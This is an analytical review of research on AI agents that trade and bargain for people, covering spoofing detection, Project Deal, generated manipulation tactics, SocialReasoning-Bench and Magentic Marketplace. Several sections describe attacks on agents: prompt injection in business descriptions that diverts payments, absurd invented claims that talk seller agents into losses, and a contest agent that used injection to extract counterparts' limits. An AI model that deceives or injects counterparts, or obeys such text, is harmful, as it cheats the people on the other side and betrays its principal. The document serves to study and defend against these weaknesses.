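Byrd concludes that the guided agents earn respectable profits without learning to spoof. The last column gives some reason to doubt this. The traders that read the order book lost almost fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that could not cancel. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that happens to hurt these traders, or a way of misleading them that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd defines spoofing in these experiments as behaviour that gets a high score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. He acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

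Wang and Wellman (2020) showed in *Market Manipulation* that a program can learn to disguise manipulation. They trained two programs against each other. One altered a stream of manipulative orders to resemble those of a market maker, while the other tried to tell the altered stream from normal trading. They then used a simulated market to test whether the disguised orders still moved prices. Some of the altered streams mimicked a particular market maker's quoting pattern and looked quite different from the original manipulation.

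In this case, the researchers supplied a manipulative strategy and the program learned only how to hide it, so the manipulation did not emerge from profit-seeking. They suggest using the disguised orders to train better detectors. That should help against similar disguises, but a manipulator with access to the new detector could train against it.

### Training a market maker against an adversary

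A principal can also train its agent against an opponent that tries to make it lose. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker this way by adding an adversary to a standard mathematical model of market making. The adversary represents other participants who want to profit at the market maker's expense. It gains whatever the market maker loses, and both learn at the same time.

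An adversary that can influence prices would push them down whenever the market maker held many shares, so the market maker has a reason to hold fewer. Spooner and Savani's agents became more cautious, although their reward did not directly penalise risk.

Spooner and Savani report that their cautious market makers did better than two conventionally trained ones on a set of standard measures, whether or not the adversary was present in the test. This may be because the conventional agents relied too heavily on the exact conditions they had trained in. The result doesn't show that caution has no downside on a real exchange, where a market maker that quotes less generously can lose business to its rivals.

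*Robust Market Making* (2025) builds on this work by letting the market maker decline to post offers, which is the surest way to avoid bad trades but earns nothing. Neither study tests the market maker against false orders. Spooner and Savani's adversary worsens market conditions but doesn't fill the order book with misleading bids, so a spoofer might still mislead a market maker that performs well against that adversary.

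## Project Deal and bargaining between unequal models

Spoofers profit from programs that misread an order book. Agents built on language models often haggle in words instead, and one can lose money to a better bargainer without being deceived. *Project Deal* (2026) measured this kind of loss in a week-long experiment that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran among its staff in December 2025.

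### Classified ads written by agents

Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the instructions for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, a workplace messaging program, and the employees could not step in or approve deals. Agents took turns in random order, so reacting quickly gave no advantage, unlike on a stock exchange.

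Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

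One employee was selling a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repair. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, a colleague's agent advertised that it had up to $100 for any kind of bike. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another market, where the seller's agent ran on Haiku, it sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

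The buyer's agent had told everyone its spending limit, which a careful human haggler would hide. The seller's agent apparently made little use of this information, asking for $25 less than the limit when a more ruthless seller might have started at $100.

### What the better model was worth

The bicycle's $27 difference is extreme, about ten times the average for sellers. The table gives the average effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

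| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so each price effect is roughly an eighth of the mean. There were 782 deals across the four markets, so the average participant took part in five or six per market. A Haiku user would therefore have lost perhaps $12 per market through worse prices.

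The deals that didn't happen may have mattered more than the worse prices. A worse price moves money from one principal to another, but a missed deal can leave both worse off unless the item goes to someone else.

The price estimates compare completed sales of the same item, but those sales are not a random sample. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate the model's effect on bargaining. The unadjusted averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. For the same item, the estimated effect of the buyer's model is less than half that, so the two groups of buyers probably bought different items.

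### Losses that are hard to notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents in real markets may not realise they are worse off.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 put the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku one. Chance could easily produce that split, but with so few people, the standard test could not have ruled out chance unless at least 20 had preferred Opus. Participants may have had a modest preference for Opus that the survey was too small to detect.

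Still, the preference was surprisingly weak, given that participants saw their results from all four markets side by side when they ranked them. One reason may be that the markets also differed in which items each person bought and sold, and getting the right snowboard matters more than saving $3. In Chen and colleagues' simulated prediction market, principals with Claude Sonnet out-earned those with Haiku under one payment rule by an average of 0.67 standard deviations of individual profit. If profits follow a bell curve, a person with the weaker model would still earn more than a person with the stronger one about a third of the time, so a single result wouldn't reliably show which model someone had.

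### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants asked their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant.

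This comparison is weaker than the one between models because people chose their own instructions. Those who asked their agents to be tough may have differed in other ways, such as in what they were selling. Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices, and the researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Still, the agents with the toughest instructions did slightly better, and more cooperative ones sometimes knowingly accepted a worse book so that everybody would get one, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать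 споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language article relaying Financial Times reporting.

### Simulated sales and broken budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found large differences between models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of real consumer products such as cars and electronics. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and the researchers varied the budget and the models. Buyers with weaker agents paid more, and sellers with weaker agents made less profit. Anthropic describes its own findings as similar.

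Some buyer agents in the simulation also agreed to prices above their budgets, and some seller agents agreed to prices below cost. Ordinary software could prevent both mistakes by refusing to complete any deal outside the principal's limits, however persuasive the other agent had been. Such a check wouldn't have helped the owner of the bicycle, though, unless she had set a minimum price above $38.

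The models in that study are older than both models in Project Deal, so its figures for how often agents make these mistakes are probably out of date. The difference between models is likely to last longer, because some people will use a weaker agent to bargain for them as long as they can choose between cheap and expensive ones.

### When the agent doesn't know what its principal wants

Project Swap suggests that bargaining skill may be the smaller problem. Each participant brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare their rankings with the agent's view of their tastes.

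The agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs of books, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs among ten books. An agent that guessed would get half of them right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but an agent this poorly informed can bargain very well for a book its principal wants less than another.

Chen and colleagues report that the experiment's 201 participants scored an average of 0.55 by their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise knowledge of preferences accounted for 85 per cent of the shortfall, so agents that knew exactly what their principals liked would have reached about 0.84. Better trading could have added only the remaining 0.05. None of this involved deceit by the agents or anyone else.

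Book swaps are unusually likely to produce this result, because no money changes hands and a tougher negotiator has less to gain. In Project Deal, people had stated their prices in the interview, so agents had fairly clear information about what counted as a good deal. Even there, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A better model might have negotiated a lower price, but that would not have prevented the duplicate purchase.

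### Is a capability gap exploitation?

Profiting from an agent's predictable weakness can be exploitation even if nobody intends it. The gap between Opus and Haiku seems at first to qualify, because a Haiku user's counterparty would gain less if the Haiku agent bargained as well as Opus does.

But much of the loss can occur before the other side does anything. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 in one market, where the Opus agent asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up. It sold for $35 in another, where the Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down by $5. The asking prices therefore accounted for $20 of the $30 difference. The buyer who paid $35 benefited from Haiku's mistake, but may have thought the price was fair.

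Anthropic's price estimates can't show whether Opus agents took more from Haiku agents than other Haiku agents did, because Anthropic assumed that the buyer's model has the same effect on the price whichever model is selling. If Opus agents did take more, that would suggest that they were responding to Haiku's weakness, rather than Haiku being an equally poor negotiator against everyone.

A trader could learn to recognise Haiku agents by their writing, buy from them, and resell the goods through an Opus agent. The average gain per item would be small, but an agent costs little to run. This would be clear exploitation, because the trader would be relying entirely on the weakness of other people's agents. Nothing like this happened in Project Deal, which Anthropic says it did not make especially competitive or adversarial.

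More hostile behaviour occurs when researchers run enough negotiations. According to The Insider, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, on subjects including employment contracts and rents. In one case, an agent used prompt injection to try to extract confidential information from its counterpart.

Most of what happened in Project Deal is better described as poor representation than as exploitation. The bicycle's owner got $27 less because of an agent she had not chosen and could not overrule, and the buyer may have done nothing unusual. The distinction matters for the remedy because punishing the buyer would achieve nothing.

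### Equal agents for everyone

The most obvious remedy is to give everybody the same model, as in the two all-Opus markets. This removes the disadvantage of a weaker model, but somebody has to pay for the better one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists writing about AI agents in digital markets, describe users as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Someone selling a $12 lamp might reasonably accept $2 less for a cheaper agent and no haggling.

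Equality would also be difficult to enforce on an open platform, because people can bring their own agents and the platform can't reliably tell from a message which model wrote it. If all the agents were identical, anyone who found a flaw in one would have found it in all of them. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that decisions can get worse overall when many people rely on the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them.

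Equal models don't guarantee equal results either. Project Swap's agents fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented, so someone who explains their preferences well will still do better than someone who doesn't. A longer interview might help many principals more than a better model would, at least when trading things that are hard to price.

### Disclosing the model

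Disclosure looks cheaper. A platform could tell each principal which model represents them and how much that model typically gains or loses on a sale. The typical gain or loss matters because the name "Haiku 4.5" means little to someone who doesn't know the $2.68 figure. A seller with this information could pay for a better agent, set a higher minimum price or handle the valuable items personally.

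Telling the counterparty which model an agent uses is riskier, because a Haiku user's opponent would learn that it was facing a weaker negotiator. The trader in the example above would no longer have to work this out. A rule requiring every agent to announce its model publicly might therefore make exploitation easier. Telling only the principal avoids this, but it doesn't help the weaker agent unless the principal acts on the information.

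Project Deal did not test disclosure, but its survey suggests that showing people their results is not enough. Participants saw four sets of results and still didn't clearly favour the markets where they had the stronger model. For the same reason, people asked to approve each deal would probably catch a duplicate snowboard more reliably than a slightly low price.

### Posted prices without haggling

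A platform could instead ban counteroffers, so that buyers can only accept or refuse the seller's price. Chen and colleagues cite eBay's move from auctions to posted prices as an example of markets keeping their rules simple because strategic behaviour is burdensome for people.

Suppose a seller values a bicycle at 20 and knows only that the next buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 20 if the bicycle sells, which happens with probability 1 − p/100. The seller's expected gain is therefore (p − 20)(1 − p/100), which is highest at p = 60. The table compares this price with the one a weaker agent might choose.

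| Posted price | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| 45 | 55% | 13.8 | 15.1 | 28.9 |

The weaker agent's price is 25 per cent too low but costs its principal only 14 per cent of the expected gain, because the lower price makes a sale more likely. If a weak agent instead found a buyer willing to pay 60 and let that buyer talk it down to 45, its principal would lose the full 15. The lower posted price also increases the total gain, since it loses fewer worthwhile trades. (The highest possible total is 32, if the bicycle changes hands whenever the buyer values it at more than 20.)

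*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies this kind of rule in a harder setting, where one side may have private information that affects what the item is worth to the other. For example, a seller may know about a hidden fault, and the price can then give buyers a clue about it. The paper shows that under broad conditions, take-it-or-leave-it offers still secure a constant fraction of the greatest possible gains from trade, whether the seller or the buyer names the price.

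The theorem assumes that both sides respond sensibly to each other, but a weak agent may fail to do so. It also concerns only the total gain, not how the two sides divide it. If buyers have learned that a low price usually means a hidden fault, a weak agent that prices a good bicycle at $38 might not sell it.

Posted prices would help weak buyers more than weak sellers. A Haiku buyer that can't haggle also can't be talked into paying more than the listed price, provided the seller has to offer everyone the same price, but a Haiku seller still has to choose a price. If both ruby sellers had sold at their asking prices, the gap between them would have shrunk from $30 to $20. The platform could narrow it further by showing sellers what similar items had recently sold for, although a ten-year-old folding bicycle with a faulty latch may have few comparable sales.

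## The Coffee Bean Marketplace and tactics found by automated search

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for weaknesses in the other side's agent. Nobody in Project Deal was looking for such weaknesses. The researchers, at Microsoft Research, had a language model invent thousands of bargaining tactics from mostly unrelated encyclopedia articles, then tried them on other agents in a simulated market.

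### One buyer, one seller and ten beans

The Coffee Bean Marketplace is a simplified version of Magentic Marketplace, a larger simulation that the next section covers. A seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. A buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so a sale at any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away.

Each agent's result is its final cash plus the value of its beans. If the buyer pays $6 each for five beans, the seller ends with $30 and five beans worth $20, a total of $50 compared with the $40 it started with. If the buyer pays $2 each for all ten, the seller ends with $20. Huang and colleagues counted an agent as vulnerable when it accepted a deal worse than walking away, which for the seller means any price below $4 a bean.

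A model read a description of the market alongside each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles and wrote about a dozen ideas for tactics per article, roughly 30,000 in all. The articles' subjects included game theory and marketing, but also Soviet history, ancient trade routes and the mathematics of neural networks. The researchers then turned each tactic into instructions for a buyer agent, which bargained with a seller over thousands of rounds. The buyer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the sellers ran on GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

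| Seller | Buyer's instructions | Negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No special tactic | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Generated tactics | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generated tactics | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Generated tactics | 17.1% |

The larger models resisted the tactics far better, but the tactics may not explain all of Qwen3-4B's losses. Huang and colleagues report a comparison without tactics only for GPT-5.1. In a different simulated market, where buyers used no such tactics, a version of Qwen3-4B acting as a seller broke its instruction not to sell below cost at a rate of 9.8 per cent (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*).

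For the stronger sellers, the loss rates may understate the damage. A seller that would have got $6 a bean but lets the buyer talk it down to $4.01 gives up almost its entire gain, yet it doesn't count as vulnerable. The rates also average over all the tactics, including useless ones that a real exploiter would drop. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the best tactic works when a buyer repeats it, which would be more informative.

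### Strange reasons for a low price

Familiar bargaining tactics mostly failed. When buyers opened with extreme offers, conceded in stages or appealed to authority, sellers kept to their prices, made counteroffers or identified the tactic in their reasoning. But some sellers accepted equally low prices when buyers gave absurd reasons for them, inventing treaties that capped the price, disasters that would soon make the beans worthless, and technical faults that prevented them from paying more.

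Huang and colleagues suspect that developers train and test models mainly against tricks that work on people. Tricks that no person would fall for would then be rare in the training data, and a model that has learned to be helpful would try to make sense of such a claim instead of dismissing it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. An invented treaty is also an appeal to authority, and the search by Wang and colleagues described earlier arrived at false rules and constraints without using encyclopedia articles. Sellers may accept the claim because they can't check it, rather than because it is strange. Researchers could test this by giving sellers an ordinary false reason and an absurd one for the same offer.

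### A search that continues after the patch

The software check on price limits described in the previous section would prevent every loss in the table. But a buyer could still talk the seller down to $4.01, so the principal would also need an agent that can resist persuasion.

When a trick stops working, an automated search can keep trying new ones without a person having to think of them. Suppose each new tactic has a 1 in 200 chance of success, roughly the rate against GPT-5.1. A buyer that tries 200 new tactics has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If a patch reduces the rate to 1 in 2,000, the buyer needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance, but each attempt is only a five-turn conversation.

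The search in this experiment was also fairly crude, because the results didn't influence which tactics the model wrote next. An exploiter could use odd source material for variety and then refine the tactics that earn the most, as Wang and colleagues' search did.

Defenders can run the same search to find some weaknesses before an exploiter does. Microsoft's *Generating data*, part of the documentation for a later benchmark, describes a tool that generates new tactics from Wikipedia and can check them against a chosen model. A fix that works against these tactics may still fail against ones nobody has generated yet.

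### Defensive instructions

That benchmark, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, tested one defence, though not in the coffee market. Agents bought a product or arranged a meeting for their principals, and the counterparty always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. An agent scored 1 if it got its principal the best outcome the other side could accept, and 0 if it got the outcome the other side liked most. All agents received a description of their role and tools. As the defence, some were also told to consult every available source and push for the best result.

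The extra instructions raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 when arranging meetings and by 0.12 when buying, but GPT-4.1 barely improved. All four models tested still did badly as buyers. In 95 per cent of purchases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back. The other three usually negotiated diligently and still got poor prices, so telling them to try harder could help only to a limited extent.

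Microsoft Research also tested agents against manipulative counterparties, whose tactics were either handmade or generated from Wikipedia. When arranging meetings, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these counterparties, and the other three models' scores fell substantially. Agents refused more often when they were buyers. Those that carried on did about as badly as they had against honest sellers, who had already taken nearly all the available value.

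These results don't show whether defensive instructions work against new tactics, because Microsoft Research doesn't report separately how much the instructions helped against manipulators. Microsoft's *Running benchmarks* lists several sets of defensive instructions that developers can test, including ones to verify information or to persist on the user's behalf. In a fair test, researchers would write the instructions after studying tactics from one group of articles, then try them against tactics from another.

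### A contest between 253 sets of instructions

People can also do the searching. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 participants from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Participants practised against each other's agents and revised their instructions before the final round. Every agent then faced every other in three settings: buying a chair, agreeing a lease and negotiating a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations. (The 180,000 mentioned in the previous section probably include these.)

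Unlike in Project Deal, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals but earned less from each one. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but the two sides together earned less. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

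Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a colder one closes 60 per cent and earns 60 points per deal. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the colder one 36. A similar pattern appeared in the lease and job negotiations, where warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. But participants chose their agents' styles, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

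The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal what they would accept, then asked a well-known negotiation coach's stock question whenever they offered something worse. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4 per cent in the contest. The agent didn't win because those ratings counted towards the overall ranking, but in a one-off sale with no ratings it would not have been penalised in this way.

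As instructed, the overall winner prepared at length before negotiating, working out its goals, an acceptable price range, what the other side probably wanted and which strategy to use. Its instructions also included safeguards to keep counterparts from extracting this plan. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test the safeguards separately, so most of this success may have come from the preparation.

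### Training a buyer against one seller

The contest changed only the agents' instructions. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller that ran on the same original model. For a completed deal at price P, the reward was

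$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. With a budget of 50, a cost of 30 and a price of 35, the buyer gets 0.75. It gets zero if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget. Software blocked the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from the kind of mistake that Huang and colleagues counted.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then conceded more until deals became frequent again, and later returned to low openings while arguing for longer. When buying one beauty product on a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon raised its offer to the full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and closed at $30.

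Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on products it hadn't seen, against sellers with different instructions and against GPT-5.4. The table compares its average reward with those of two buyers without that training.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Told to beg | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
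| Told to insult | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Told to refuse nearly everything | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |

The gains carried over when GPT-5.4 was the seller, but the trained buyer earned only about half as much as it did against the familiar seller. GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer also fell by about half against the new seller, so much of the drop probably comes from the seller's toughness rather than its unfamiliarity.

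The trained buyer's overall average of 0.408 may be too high. Liu and colleagues give the same number for its average share in completed deals, and it completed only 75 per cent of its negotiations. If the failures count as zero, the overall average should be about 0.31, which is still higher than GPT-5.4's.

The trained buyer relied largely on low opening offers, which Huang and colleagues found sellers could resist. The two findings are easier to reconcile if a seller can avoid selling at a loss but give up most of its possible profit.

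### New buyers and new games

In their multi-buyer study, Liu and colleagues instead trained a seller, which negotiated privately with several buyers at once and had too few messages to bargain at length with all of them. General-purpose models tended to settle with a buyer who made a good early offer, while the trained seller learned to keep looking for the buyer with the largest budget.

The seller made 99.5 per cent of its deals with the richest buyer when it faced the kind of buyers it had trained against. That fell to 70.7 per cent against five buyers running on a mix of models, with different budgets. Its average reward fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, and it still did better than every model it was compared with, though by a smaller margin. But the new market was easier in one respect, because the richest buyer made the highest opening offer in 63.7 per cent of cases. The result is good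 evidence that the seller can still do well against unfamiliar buyers, but not that it could in a harder market.

Changing the task can matter more than changing the opponent. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of the Qwen3-4B model on each of six tasks and tested every copy on all six. Training on sales from Craigslist, a classified-ads site, raised the score in another price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on meeting schedules lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17.

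Scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 in Hua and colleagues' adaptation of the SocialReasoning-Bench purchase task but close to zero in the original. A principal who picks an agent for its benchmark score could get a very different result when the agent deals with real sellers.

Training could help defend an agent too. Training a copy directly on the purchase task raised its score from 0.17 to 0.84, slightly above GPT-4.1's. Hua and colleagues didn't test the copy against the strange claims that Huang and colleagues used on a model of the same size and family, so it may have become a better bargainer without becoming harder to fool.

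## Magentic Marketplace and misleading sellers

The coffee market had only one buyer and one seller. It was based on *Magentic Marketplace*, a larger market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Arizona State University, built. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses compete for customers, and agents represent both sides. Competition should protect a customer from a bad offer, but only if the customer's agent looks at more than one offer.

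### Searching, asking and paying

The main experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor for work on their home, and the researchers invented all the menus, prices and requests. A purchase goes through four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of business names and descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or parking.
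3. A business replies with a message or with an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks any of these is worth nothing. Customer i's utility from transaction j is

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the price, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything and 0 if it doesn't, and $V_i$ is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $9 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of 13, and paying $9 at one without music gives −9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases, so it leaves out what the businesses earn.

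### More choice, worse purchases

Under ideal search, each agent started with the three businesses that suited its customer best. Several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare.

Under realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and read through pages of ten results, which the platform matched on menu items alone. The commercial models still did better than picking at random among the businesses with the right menu, or picking the cheapest of them. Both rules are easy to beat because they ignore the extras.

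Agents did worse when the search returned more businesses. The table shows approximate welfare from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study. Maximum welfare was about 2,200.

| Customer's model | Up to 3 results | Up to 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100–1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
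| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The range for GPT-5 reflects a disagreement between sources. Microsoft's text gives 1,400, but Bansal and colleagues report a fall of 44 per cent, which would leave about 1,100.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its purchases still got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept poor proposals that arrive early.

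### Taking the first offer

The researchers also tested whether agents favour whichever business replies first. The table, also from Microsoft's summary, shows how often each model paid for the first, second or third proposal it received.

| Customer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
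| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues call this habit first-proposal bias and say that it gives response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The bias is hard to doubt, but its size is much less certain. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of only 4.5. All these percentages fit counts out of 15 (14 out of 15 is 93.3 per cent), so each row may be based on about 15 purchases. In that case, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on a single customer who bought from the third business.

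It is also unclear how much quality the agents gave up. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customers lost nothing by taking the first offer. A test in which the best offer arrives last would be more informative.

### How a timing rule rewards the fastest seller

Suppose three restaurants can serve the flautas with live music. Two of them check their kitchens first and send proposals at $9 and $10 after twenty seconds. The third sends a ready-made proposal at $18 within one second. The meal is worth $22 to the customer, so an agent that pays for the first acceptable proposal gains $4 for its customer, when it could have gained $13 by waiting for the $9 proposal.

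The agents in the experiment knew the average price, so a proposal as bad as $18 might have made them wait. But a fast restaurant charging $12 would probably have seemed reasonable.

This weakness depends on the platform as well as the agent. The platform delivers each proposal as soon as it arrives, so the agent can pay before it has seen the others. This gives businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, much as trading firms on a continuous exchange spend money on speed. The platform could also quietly favour some businesses, since delaying a rival's proposals by a second or two could lose that rival most of its sales.

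### Holding proposals and shuffling them

The platform could instead hold all proposals for, say, thirty seconds and then show them together in random order. As in a batch auction, a reply after one second would have no advantage over a reply after twenty, but the customer's agent would still have to choose between the proposals.

Businesses can easily get around holding if the platform holds only formal proposals. In Magentic Marketplace they can also send ordinary messages, so a fast restaurant could put its price in a message while its rivals' proposals were still being held. That price might influence even an agent that waited for the proposals. In a simulated market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer anchored later ones, including those from traders on the other side who had not yet posted. The platform would have to hold prices in messages too, which would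 slow haggling because every counteroffer would wait for the next release.

A business could also submit several proposals under different names to improve its chance of appearing first. Random order helps only if the platform can limit each business to one proposal.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a stricter rule in its simulated market. Four merchants bid at the same time without seeing each other's offers, and the customer always takes the offer with the highest utility. Speed therefore gives no advantage, but because the customer never chooses wrongly, the study can't show how a biased agent would behave.

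A customer could use ordinary software, without waiting for the platform to act, to block their agent's payments until three proposals had arrived or a minute had passed. The agent might still favour the first proposal, but it would at least have seen the alternatives.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test any of these rules, and there appears to be no published test of holding and shuffling proposals. There is some indirect evidence that this would help. In the search-order test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three list positions about equally often. This suggests that they favor the first proposal because they don't wait for others, rather than because they generally prefer whatever comes first.

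*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels shown side by side, in both possible orders. Five small or older models took the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels. If a market showed offers in random order, most current models would therefore probably compare them. The other five would choose more or less at random, which would be fair to the businesses but wouldn't help the customer.

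Agents do seem to respond to market rules in other settings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences work even better with language-model agents than with people. When a rule rewarded misstating preferences, the agents did so thoroughly.

### False credentials, fake reviews and hidden instructions

A slow seller can try to win customers with lies instead. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put five kinds of manipulation in their descriptions and compared the results with honest descriptions:

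- **False credentials**, such as a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide.
- **False popularity**, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and invented reviews.
- **Fear**, such as warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **Basic prompt injection**, which told agents to choose this business.
- **Strong prompt injection**, which added a fake emergency and accused competitors of crimes or disease outbreaks.

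The researchers counted how many payments went to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but strong prompt injection diverted some of its payments when ordering food. Prompt injection often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

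Bansal and colleagues group GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but Microsoft's summary describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Counting payments shows whether a tactic works but not how much a customer could lose to it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that possible loss by adding a sales claim to one of two matched products and raising its price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of added sentence looked equally strong, each winning at least 95 per cent of choices. But the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

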